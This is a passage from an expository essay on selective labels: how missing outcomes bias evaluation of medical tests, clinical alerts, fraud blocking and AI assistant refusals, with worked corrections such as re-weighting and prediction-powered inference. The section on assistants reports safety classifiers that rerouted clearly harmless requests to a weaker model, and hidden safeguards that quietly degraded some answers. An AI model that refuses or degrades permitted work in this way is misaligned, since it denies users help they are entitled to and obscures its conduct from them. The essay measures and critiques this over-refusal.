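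Closer agreement with the experts came with much less accurate predictions of the known outcomes. Both expert-weighted versions had a higher squared error on those outcomes than the roughly 0.218 that would result from predicting a 68% chance of recovery for everyone. The strongly weighted model gave low chances even to patients who had recovered. A model can also match the experts by making low predictions, without learning much from their estimates. Among models built from decision trees, one that counted every hidden outcome as a failure to recover had a gap of 0.140 from the experts, compared with 0.164 for one trained on their average estimates.

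The study presents the choice between these models as a trade-off and does not treat the experts' guesses as the truth. The two kinds of error also have different consequences. If a prediction is too high, treatment may continue longer than it should, but the patient's course will eventually show the mistake. Doctors may withdraw treatment because of a prediction that is too low, and then nobody will learn that it was wrong.

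### Patients whom nobody tests

In diagnosis, the missing information is often whether the patient had the disease. Doctors may confirm a suspicious result with a biopsy but send most people with a negative result home without one. If researchers estimate the first test's accuracy using only patients who had the biopsy, the estimate has *verification bias*.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients test positive. Doctors biopsy 160 of them and find disease in 80. They also biopsy 40 of the 800 patients who tested negative and find disease in 2. Among the biopsied patients, the test was positive for 80 of the 82 with disease, an apparent sensitivity of 98%, and negative for 38 of the 118 without disease, an apparent specificity of 32%.

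Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983, in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*. Let *t* = 1 be a positive test, *y* = 1 disease, and *a* = 1 a biopsy. Then

sensitivity = P(*t* = 1) × P(*y* = 1 | *t* = 1, *a* = 1) / [P(*t* = 1) × P(*y* = 1 | *t* = 1, *a* = 1) + P(*t* = 0) × P(*y* = 1 | *t* = 0, *a* = 1)].

The formula applies the disease rate found by biopsy to everyone with the same test result. Here, 50% of the 200 positives is 100 cases and 5% of the 800 negatives is 40, so the corrected sensitivity is 100/140, or 71%. The same calculation for people without disease gives a specificity of 760/860, or 88%.

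This is re-weighting, in which each biopsied negative patient counts as 20 people, and it has the same weaknesses as in lending. One more case among the 40 would lower the estimated sensitivity to 63%. The correction also assumes that outcomes are missing at random among patients with the same test result. If doctors chose negative patients with worrying symptoms for biopsy, and only 1% of the other 760 had the disease, the true sensitivity would be about 91%. Researchers can apply the formula separately to patients with different symptoms, but only if the data include those symptoms.

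### Heart models that fail on untested patients

Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* that unrecorded reasons for testing can even reverse a model's ranking of patients. They studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in blood flow to the heart. Some forms are clear on an ECG, but others can occur with a normal ECG, and doctors test for those because of symptoms or blood results.

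In an invented example, 50 patients with a normal ECG and 50 with an abnormal ECG have a form of the disease that an ECG cannot show. Another 150 patients with an abnormal ECG have a form that it can show. Doctors test 80% of patients with an abnormal ECG. Among patients with a normal ECG, they test mainly those with severe symptoms, so they test 40 of the 50 who have the disease and 40 of the 950 who do not.

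| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Disease among all patients | 5% | 20% |
| Disease among tested patients | 40/80 = 50% | 160/800 = 20% |
| Disease among untested patients | 10/920 = 1% | 40/200 = 20% |

A model trained on the tested patients predicts a higher risk for a normal ECG than for an abnormal one. The Begg and Greenes correction doesn't help if it uses only the ECG, because it applies the 50% to everyone whose ECG is normal. Schubert and colleagues found the same in a simulation, where weighting by the ECG alone left the AUC among untested patients at 0.378. Weighting by the true testing probabilities, which also depended on information outside the ECG, raised it to 0.638, as did training only on the visible form of the disease.

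They then looked for the problem in a US emergency department. They trained three models to predict which patients would receive a stent or bypass surgery, using data from patients who had undergone cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The AUCs among these patients were 0.740 to 0.770. Nobody knows which untested patients would have needed such a procedure, so for them the researchers used major cardiac events within 30 days as a proxy label. The AUCs among untested patients were 0.381 to 0.478, meaning that patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

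The choice of training label greatly affected performance. Schubert and colleagues trained separate models for different forms of acute coronary syndrome on data from a hospital in Chongqing, China, and evaluated them on the untested US patients. Models of three kinds of heart attack had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model of unstable angina, which often doesn't show on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.310, and a model of all forms combined had an AUC of 0.517.

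These results fit the explanation in the table, but they don't prove it. The US comparison uses different outcomes for tested and untested patients, and a frail patient may die within 30 days without ever having been a candidate for surgery. The unstable angina result may also have a simpler cause, because the Chongqing patients without unstable angina included people with heart attacks. A high score may therefore partly mean that the ECG does not look like a heart attack. That model also ranked US patients who *had* undergone catheterisation the wrong way round, with an AUC of 0.402 for cardiac events. Whatever the cause, an AUC of 0.77 among tested patients was little guide to performance in the far larger group whom doctors had not tested.

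### When some groups get fewer tests

Missing diagnoses can also make a disease look more common in one group of patients than in another when it isn't. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) reports that untested patients are commonly counted as healthy. Suppose 10% of each of two groups have a disease, but doctors test 80% of the sick people in the first group and 50% in the second. If the records count untested patients as healthy, the disease appears to affect 8% of the first group and 5% of the second. A model trained on those records may then recommend fewer tests for the second group, which already gets too few.

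Researchers who want to measure unequal testing need to estimate risk among people who were never tested. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, tried to estimate this for breast cancer among 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. About half had a mammogram in the following ten years, and 3% of those tested were diagnosed. Published statistics suggested a rate of about 2% for all women of that age, which implies about 1% among those not tested. The researchers built the 2% overall rate into a model of both cancer risk and testing.

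Their model produced a plausible age pattern with that figure, but without it estimated that risk falls as women approach 45, which contradicts medical evidence. The model also predicted later diagnoses among initially untested women who returned for a follow-up visit. The cancer rate was 4.1% in the fifth with the highest estimated risk and 1.6% in the fifth with the lowest.

Black and Asian women appeared less likely to be tested than white women at the same risk, but the groups were small and both confidence intervals included no difference. The estimates also rely on the assumption that some characteristics, such as height, affect testing only through cancer risk. They are weak evidence of unequal testing, but the study shows how one reliable figure from outside the hospital can improve a model, much as knowing the overall share of bads helped Crook and Banasik set a cut-off.

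### Running a model silently

Before launch, a hospital can run a model on current patients without showing anyone its predictions, so they can't affect treatment. In the alarm example, this silent trial would give the correct sensitivity of 80%, and 53% of the model's alarms would be right.

A silent trial measures a model's accuracy under existing care, not what its accuracy would be if patients went untreated. If doctors already rescue some of the patients the model flags, those alarms will look false, though they would have added little. A silent trial also cannot show how staff will respond to the alarm or whether their response will help, and it doesn't provide diagnoses for patients whom doctors don't test. To get those diagnoses, a hospital could offer a blood test to a random sample of patients with negative predictions. Cardiac catheterisation would be hard to justify for this purpose,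 so the hospital would have to follow those patients up and count later events instead.

Silent running is the easiest of these methods to defend, because patients get the care they would have had anyway. The hospital still has to decide in advance what a researcher should do if the model predicts that a patient is in immediate danger. The silent period also needs an end date, because once there is good evidence that the alarm helps, keeping it silent deprives patients of a benefit.

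### Withholding alerts at random

After launch, a hospital can hide a random share of alerts from staff. These patients still get ordinary care, and their outcomes show what would have happened without the alert. In the example, 53% of them would deteriorate, compared with 13% of patients whose alerts staff saw. The hospital would learn that the predictions were accurate and that acting on them worked.

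Unlike random approval in lending, withholding alerts puts most of the harm on patients. Withholding 150 alerts would lead to about 60 preventable deteriorations. But an effect this large would usually be clear after about 20 withheld alerts and about 8 preventable deteriorations, so the hospital could stop then. A smaller benefit would take more patients to detect, but each withheld alert would do less harm.

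Withholding alerts is therefore defensible only while the hospital does not know whether they help. They might not, for example, if false alarms distract staff or lead to unnecessary antibiotics. Staff must remain free to treat anyone they are worried about, and the hospital needs a rule for stopping early. The hospital can reduce the risk further by withholding only alerts just above the threshold, but it then learns nothing about the patients at greatest risk.

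Staff who have used an alarm may learn to spot the same signs without it, so cases where the alarm is withheld become less typical of care without the system. Van Amsterdam and colleagues instead recommend a *cluster randomised trial*, in which only some caregivers, chosen at random, have access to the model. Comparing the two groups shows whether patients do better overall with the model. If the model also runs silently for the caregivers without access, the hospital can measure its accuracy when its predictions don't affect care. Such a trial is easiest to justify when the hospital cannot introduce the system everywhere at once.

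### Modelling the effect of treatment

If a hospital cannot run an experiment, it can try to estimate each patient's risk with and without treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such models over ordinary outcome predictions when the aim is to improve treatment decisions. The radiotherapy model predicted how long each patient would live. It would have identified the right patients if it had instead predicted how much longer each would live with treatment than without it.

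The hospital estimates both risks from existing records by comparing treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics. This changes nobody's care, so the ethical question is whether the estimate is reliable enough to act on. The comparison requires overlap, meaning that similar patients include both treated and untreated ones, and there is none among flagged patients if staff treat everyone the alarm flags. It also requires that staff had no unrecorded reasons for treating some patients and not others. If they leave flagged patients untreated because they look well, those patients' outcomes will make the alarm seem less accurate and the treatment less useful than they are.

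### Monitoring only what treatment has not changed

A model that was accurate at launch can become unreliable as patients or medical practice change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues noted that guidance from US and European medicines regulators on monitoring such models concentrated on predictive performance, which successful treatment distorts.

One solution is to check predictions only for untreated patients. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows when this works. Untreated patients are mostly low-risk, so the model's overall AUC or error rate among them is misleading. The paper's method compares outcomes with predictions at each level of predicted risk, adds up the differences over time, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit.

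The method is valid if doctors choose whom to treat using only the prediction and other recorded facts. It also works if they use unrecorded facts, provided the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose the model predicts a 30% risk for a group of patients, but only 20% of the untreated ones deteriorate because doctors treated those who looked sickest. If that 20% later rises to 28% and doctors have not changed how they choose, the risk for the whole group has risen by 8 percentage points.

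The method can become less effective when doctors trust the model. In one simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and almost no one below it. When risk changed mainly among high-risk patients, the monitor took much longer to detect the change because hardly any of those patients remained untreated. In another simulation, doctors began to rely more on an unrecorded sign just as the model got worse, and the monitor's chance of detecting the problem fell by 30%.

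Feng and colleagues (2023) compared ways of monitoring the readmission model. A simple check of how often its predictions came true, ignoring the effect of treatment, was erratic. It reacted fastest when the model got worse for all patients, but partly because the follow-up appointments had already made the predictions look wrong. When the model got worse for only some patients, the check could be among the slowest to react. Among the methods that accounted for treatment, the most sensitive looked for any group of patients whose predicted risks were too extreme.

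That method worked about as well with ordinary records as with data from patients whose follow-up appointments had been assigned partly at random, but with ordinary records it still requires that doctors have no unrecorded reasons for their choices. For monitoring the average reliability of predictions, random assignment helped when the model got worse at predicting outcomes for patients with an appointment, who were less common in the ordinary records. It slowed detection when the model got worse for patients without an appointment, because it left fewer of them to observe.

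## AI systems that block payments, refuse requests or advise people

A payment company that blocks a card payment is in nearly the same position as a lender that rejects an applicant. Cardholders usually dispute fraudulent charges within weeks or months, but a blocked payment leaves no charge to dispute. An AI assistant that refuses a request is less like a lender, because it is rarely possible to tell whether even an answered request led to harm. An AI system that gives advice is less like a lender still, because the results appear outside the system and the advice has already changed them.

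### Inferring whether blocked payments were fraudulent

*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) applies reject inference to a language-model agent, using payment data from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. In this design, a conventional model and a set of rules screen every payment and pass the risky or unclear ones to the agent. The agent compares each of these with up to 15 of the user's recent payments, rates its risk from 1 to 5, and blocks it if the rating is 4 or 5.

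Once a week, a language model studies past mistakes and proposes rules for correcting borderline decisions. An ordinary program tests the rules, and only those that pass take effect. Some rules block payments at level 3. The program can test these directly, because level-3 payments went through and the company later learned which were fraudulent. Other rules release payments at level 4, for which there are no outcomes. The program therefore uses proxy labels:

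1. Collect level-3 payments old enough for disputes to have arrived.
2. Find a description that fits mostly genuine payments, such as small payments to somebody the user has paid before. (This example is invented, because the company keeps its real rules secret.)
3. Use the fraud rate among these payments as an estimate for level-4 payments with the same description.
4. Release those level-4 payments if even the upper confidence limit of the estimate is below the share of fraud among all the payments the agent blocks.

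This again relies on the missing-at-random assumption, which treats level-3 and level-4 payments with the same description as equally likely to be fraudulent, although the agent rated the level-4 payments as riskier.

Tan and colleagues tested the proxy by replaying nine weeks of payments, 16,140 in total, of which 813 were fraudulent. They then repeated the test with true outcomes in place of the proxy labels. The table compares both versions with a conventional gradient boosting model that blocked 5% of payments. Recall is the share of fraud that a system blocks.

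| | Proxy labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in recall | 12.3 points | 15.0 points |
| Gain in recall, weighted by value | 11.7 points | 14.2 points |
| Share of payments blocked | 6.08% | 6.55% |

Reject inference did not produce the agent's 12.3-point gain in recall, because release rules only let payments through and so cannot catch more fraud. Without any rules, the agent's recall was already 5.0 points above the conventional model's. The rest of the gain came from rules that block level-3 payments, whose outcomes are known. The agent also blocked more payments than the conventional model. When the number of blocked payments was equal, the agent's recall was 8.2 points higher than the conventional model's and 3.7 points higher than that of a version retrained monthly. The 3.7-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

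The comparison does show that with true labels instead of the proxy, the system would have blocked about 76 more payments, of which about 22 were fraudulent and 54 genuine. The proxy's errors therefore made the system release slightly too many payments, as expected if level-4 payments are riskier than similar level-3 ones. The real number of genuine payments affected would be higher, because the test data include every fraud but only a sample of the genuine payments.

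Tan and colleagues consider the proxy practical, but they warn that the result does not mean the proxy identifies the true status of individual blocked payments. True outcomes were available only because the company's existing screening had let all 16,140 payments through. The test therefore covers payments that the agent would have blocked but the existing system allowed, and gives no evidence about payments the existing system stopped.

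In live use, once a rule blocks a certain kind of payment, the company also stops seeing the outcomes that would show the rule is out of date.

### Releasing a random share of blocked payments

In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat gave the example of a fraud model that performed well when first tested and a successor, built the same way a year later, that looked much worse. He attributed the decline mainly to the first model, which had blocked much of the fraud that the second needed to learn from, although fraudsters also adapt. A payment company can avoid this problem by letting through some of the payments it would otherwise block, and Manapat described how Stripe did so.

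The simplest remedy is to let through a random 5% of the payments the model would block. In Manapat's illustration, a model scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 that score above 50. The company lets 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each of the 5,000 represents 20 payments, so the company estimates that 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent and that 80% of the model's blocks are correct. It also knows of 10,000 frauds among the payments the model would allow, so it estimates that the model catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. When the company trains its next model, it gives each of the 5,000 payments a weight of 20.

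Stripe released more of the payments just above the cut-off and very few of those with the highest scores, to avoid wasting money on obvious fraud. As in the uneven lending plan, it weighted each released payment by 1 divided by its chance of release. The table is based on Manapat's example of four payments that went through.

| Score | Chance of going through | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
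| 10 | 100% | Genuine | 1 |
| 45 | 100% | Fraud | 1 |
| Between 50 and 62 | 25% | Genuine | 4 |
| 65 | 20% | Fraud | 5 |

With a cut-off of 50, the last two payments represent nine blocks, five of them fraudulent, so 56% of blocks are correct. The model catches five of the six frauds, or 83%. With a cut-off of 62, every block is correct and the model still catches 83% of the frauds. Four payments are far too few for a real decision, but the same calculation on a large sample can test any number of new cut-offs or models without another experiment.

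Very small chances of release make the estimates unstable. If the company releases one in 10,000 of the payments with the highest score, each released payment counts as 10,000. Stripe's estimates covered the previous 90 days and jumped whenever such a payment entered or left that period.

Fraudsters also retry blocked payments, and someone who makes ten attempts with a stolen card, each with a 5% chance of release, has a 40% chance of getting at least one through. Manapat recommended making one random decision for the whole checkout session, which also prevents related attempts from counting as independent evidence.

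The cost of the experiment is easier to control than in lending, because each payment has a known value and disputes arrive sooner than loan defaults. Manapat suggested setting a monthly budget, such as $10,000, for fraud that the company deliberately allows. But the merchant normally loses the money when a cardholder disputes a payment, so the payment company also has to decide who will cover the losses.

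### Requests that an assistant refuses or reroutes

General-purpose assistants refuse some requests, and developers may send others to a weaker model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it and the user is notified. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average, and the classifiers sometimes flag harmless requests.

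That 5%, like a lender's rejection rate, does not show how many of the decisions were wrong. Anthropic expected that many would be. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The biology classifier was also very broad. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" was rerouted to the weaker model. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that had reduced biology-related rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests.

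A developer can sample requests to estimate how often reviewers would agree with the classifier. The text of a request still exists after a refusal, and Anthropic keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to help find false positives. Suppose a classifier reroutes 40,000 sessions, and reviewers read a random sample of 400 and judge 296 harmless. The developer can estimate that 74% of reroutings were unnecessary, with a margin of about 4 points either way.

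To find dangerous requests that the classifier missed, reviewers also have to sample the other 960,000 sessions. If they read 1,000 and find two, the best estimate is 1,920 misses, with a 95% confidence interval of about 230 to 6,900. They would learn more by reading extra requests that scored just below the classifier's threshold and weighting them as Stripe weighted payments.

The reviewers' judgements are still proxy labels. Reviewers see the same words as the classifier, and a student and an attacker can send identical requests. Anthropic notes that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so reviewers may mark some of these requests as harmless too.

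User complaints can reveal some mistakes, but only if users know what happened. At launch, Anthropic's Fable 5 had hidden safeguards that made it less effective at helping to develop competing AI models. Users who got a worse answer because of these safeguards would not have known to complain. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026), and later told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible.

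No sample of refused requests can show whether answering them would have caused harm. A lender that approves an applicant it would normally reject eventually gets a repayment record, but a developer that answers a request it would normally refuse usually gets only the rest of the conversation. The developer does not see what the user does with the answer, and any harm might come years later, with no visible connection to the request. A refusal might also prevent nothing, because the user could get the same help elsewhere.

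The developer could let the stronger model write an answer without sending it, much as a hospital can run a prediction model without showing clinicians its predictions. Experts could then judge how useful the answer would have been to an attacker. This would show what information the user was refused, but not what they would have done with it.

### When one mistake is too costly

Random release is acceptable for card payments, because the company can afford the largest possible loss from any one payment, but not for requests that might help somebody build a biological weapon. Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology queries to Fable 5 because, it wrote, the consequences of misuse "could potentially be catastrophic".

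The developer would also learn very little from releasing such requests. Suppose that one in 100,000 flagged requests would lead to a disaster if answered. If the developer answered 400 of them at random, there would be a 99.6% chance of no disaster. Even if the developer could detect every disaster, seeing none would show only that the rate was probably below about one in 130. To estimate the rate with any precision, the developer would have to answer hundreds of thousands of requests and wait for several disasters.

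The developer could still let the model answer some requests in the safety margin, if experts agree that the answers could do little damage. It can also give more access to people it has vetted, as Anthropic does for selected cybersecurity organisations and biology researchers. But these users are like the applicants whom loan officers approve despite their scores. Their good behaviour is poor evidence of what other people would do with the same answers.

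### What happens after people take advice

Developers rarely learn what happened after their assistants gave advice. Even if a user reports back, the developer cannot tell what would have happened without the advice. To find that out, researchers need to randomly assign people to different conversations and contact them later.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied whether 2,302 people in the UK followed advice from GPT-4o. Most talked to it for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later, when 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

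The advice had no detectable lasting benefit compared with a chat about hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of well-being. At the follow-up, they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. The study cannot show whether either conversation was better than none, because everyone talked to a chatbot.

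The results could easily have been misleading without the control group, whose members talked about hobbies. Participants who followed the personal advice improved by 0.11 more than those who did not, but this is not good evidence that the advice worked, because the same difference in the hobby group was 0.17. People who act on suggestions may be more motivated to change their lives anyway, or more inclined to report improvements. About 6% to 8% of participants developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, but the rates were similar in every group, so they are not good evidence that the personal advice caused harm.

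This study also left some outcomes unobserved, because an automated filter replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without the filter, 22 people would have seen at least one such reply. The filter was a sensible protection, but the trial therefore has no data on what those replies would have done. Participants also reported their own behaviour, and some may have said they followed advice when they had not.

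Without a control group, a developer can credit an AI system with changes that would have happened anyway. In the trial reported in *Bloom* (2025), people who used an AI activity coach increased their weekly exercise by 334 MET-minutes, a measure that counts strenuous minutes more heavily. The control group, who had no language model, increased theirs by 346. A developer who measured only the coach's users before and after could have credited it with nearly doubling their activity. Individual changes varied so widely that the small difference between the groups means little.

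Some AI tools may do better. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being tool for students, found statistically significant but very small improvements in loneliness and sense of belonging. Trials of this kind tend to be short, though. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied 981 people for four weeks, and *Tailored to you* (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about their relationships over five days. Both periods are too short to show whether advice to leave a partner or change career was good.

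A developer that surveys its ordinary users faces selective labels again, because it gets outcomes only from those who reply. Suppose 75.6% of respondents say they followed the advice. If their answers are honest, the true share among all users is between 72% and 77% when 95% of users respond, and between 8% and 98% when only 10% do.

### Using another model to grade the answers

Outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have another language model grade an assistant's answers. As with earlier forms of extrapolation, developers may then treat the assigned labels as real observations.

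Luettgau and colleagues' filter was 96% accurate at separating safe from harmful advice when tested against experts' ratings. Reviewers later read the replies it had flagged during the trial and concluded that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful. That figure leaves out any harmful replies the filter missed, just as a study of biopsied patients can leave out people whose disease a test failed to detect.

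*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a grader's average error with a smaller set of true labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the basic formula as

θ̂ = (1/*n*) Σ ŷ_i − (1/*m*) Σ (ŷ_j − y_j).

Here ŷ is the grader's label and *y* is the true one. The first sum covers the *n* cases that have only the grader's label, and the second covers the *m* cases that have both labels. The formula subtracts the grader's average error from its average label.

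Of the 40,000 rerouted requests, reviewers checked 400 and judged 74% of them harmless. A grader marked only 62% of the same 400 as harmless, which is 12 percentage points too low if the reviewers' judgements are correct. If the grader marks 60% of the other 39,600 as harmless, the corrected estimate is 60% + 12% = 72%.

The reviewers' sample could have provided an estimate by itself, but adding the grades makes it more precise if the grader agrees with the reviewers often enough. If the two disagreed on 64 of the 400 requests, the margin of error would shrink from 4.3 points to 3.8. The developer would need about 120 more reviews to get the same precision without the grader. With a much worse grader, the basic formula can be less precise than the reviewers' sample alone. A tuned version avoids this by giving the grades less weight.

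Chen and colleagues show that the estimate is right on average however bad the grader is. This requires the cases with true labels to be a random sample, so that the other true labels are missing completely at random. The lender with 1,000 applicants doesn't meet this condition. Its accepted-only model, used as the grader, predicts that 85 of the 450 rejects, or 18.9%, would default.

| True outcomes come from | Model's prediction for those people | Their actual default rate | Corrected estimate for rejects |
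|---|---|---|---|
| The 550 accepts | 11.8% | 11.8% | 18.9% |
| 45 rejects approved at random | 18.9% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The model's average error is zero among the accepted cases, so the formula leaves its prediction unchanged. With the 45 random approvals, the formula gives the correct rate, assuming the sample matches all the rejected cases. Prediction-powered inference does not improve on the model's prediction for a group without outcomes from that group.

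The method's estimates also depend on what the "true" labels measure. A payment company can use disputes over randomly released payments as labels, and a developer can use later reports from a random sample of people who took advice. For refusals, the only available labels are usually reviewers' judgements, so the method can estimate only what reviewers would have decided.

### Finding the cases that a grader misses

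A grader's errors do more damage when they depend on what the researcher is studying. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a language model to label 35,618 LinkedIn job advertisements as remote or not, then compared pay between the two groups. The usual check is to read the advertisements labelled remote and count the mistakes. It would have found very few, even though the model had missed 55% of the remote jobs.

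The model tended to recognise remote jobs when a short advertisement said at the top that the job was remote, and to miss them when a long one mentioned it once. Long advertisements were usually for better-paid jobs, so the remote jobs it missed paid about 8% more than similar ones it found. Remote jobs appeared to pay about 9% more than comparable jobs based on the model's labels, and about 15% more after correction. If the model had missed the same number of remote jobs at random, the error in this estimate would have been about two-thirds smaller.

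Labelling more advertisements would only have made the wrong estimate look more certain. Farahat drew 200 new samples of the same size from the data, and the usual 95% confidence interval contained the correct value in none of them.

Farahat's remedy is to have readers check a random sample of the advertisements labelled remote and of those labelled not remote. The readers sample separately within sets of similar jobs, and prediction-powered inference corrects the estimate for each set. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the large group labelled not remote, where one checked advertisement can represent 300. The readers should not see the pay, because judgements about whether a job was remote followed pay more closely when a reader could see it, though the evidence for this effect is not conclusive.

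A developer checking refusals can take the same precautions by sampling answered requests as well as refused ones and hiding the classifier's decision from the reviewers. But Farahat's readers could get the answer from the advertisement itself, whereas even a reviewer who reads a conversation without error can seldom tell what the user did afterwards.
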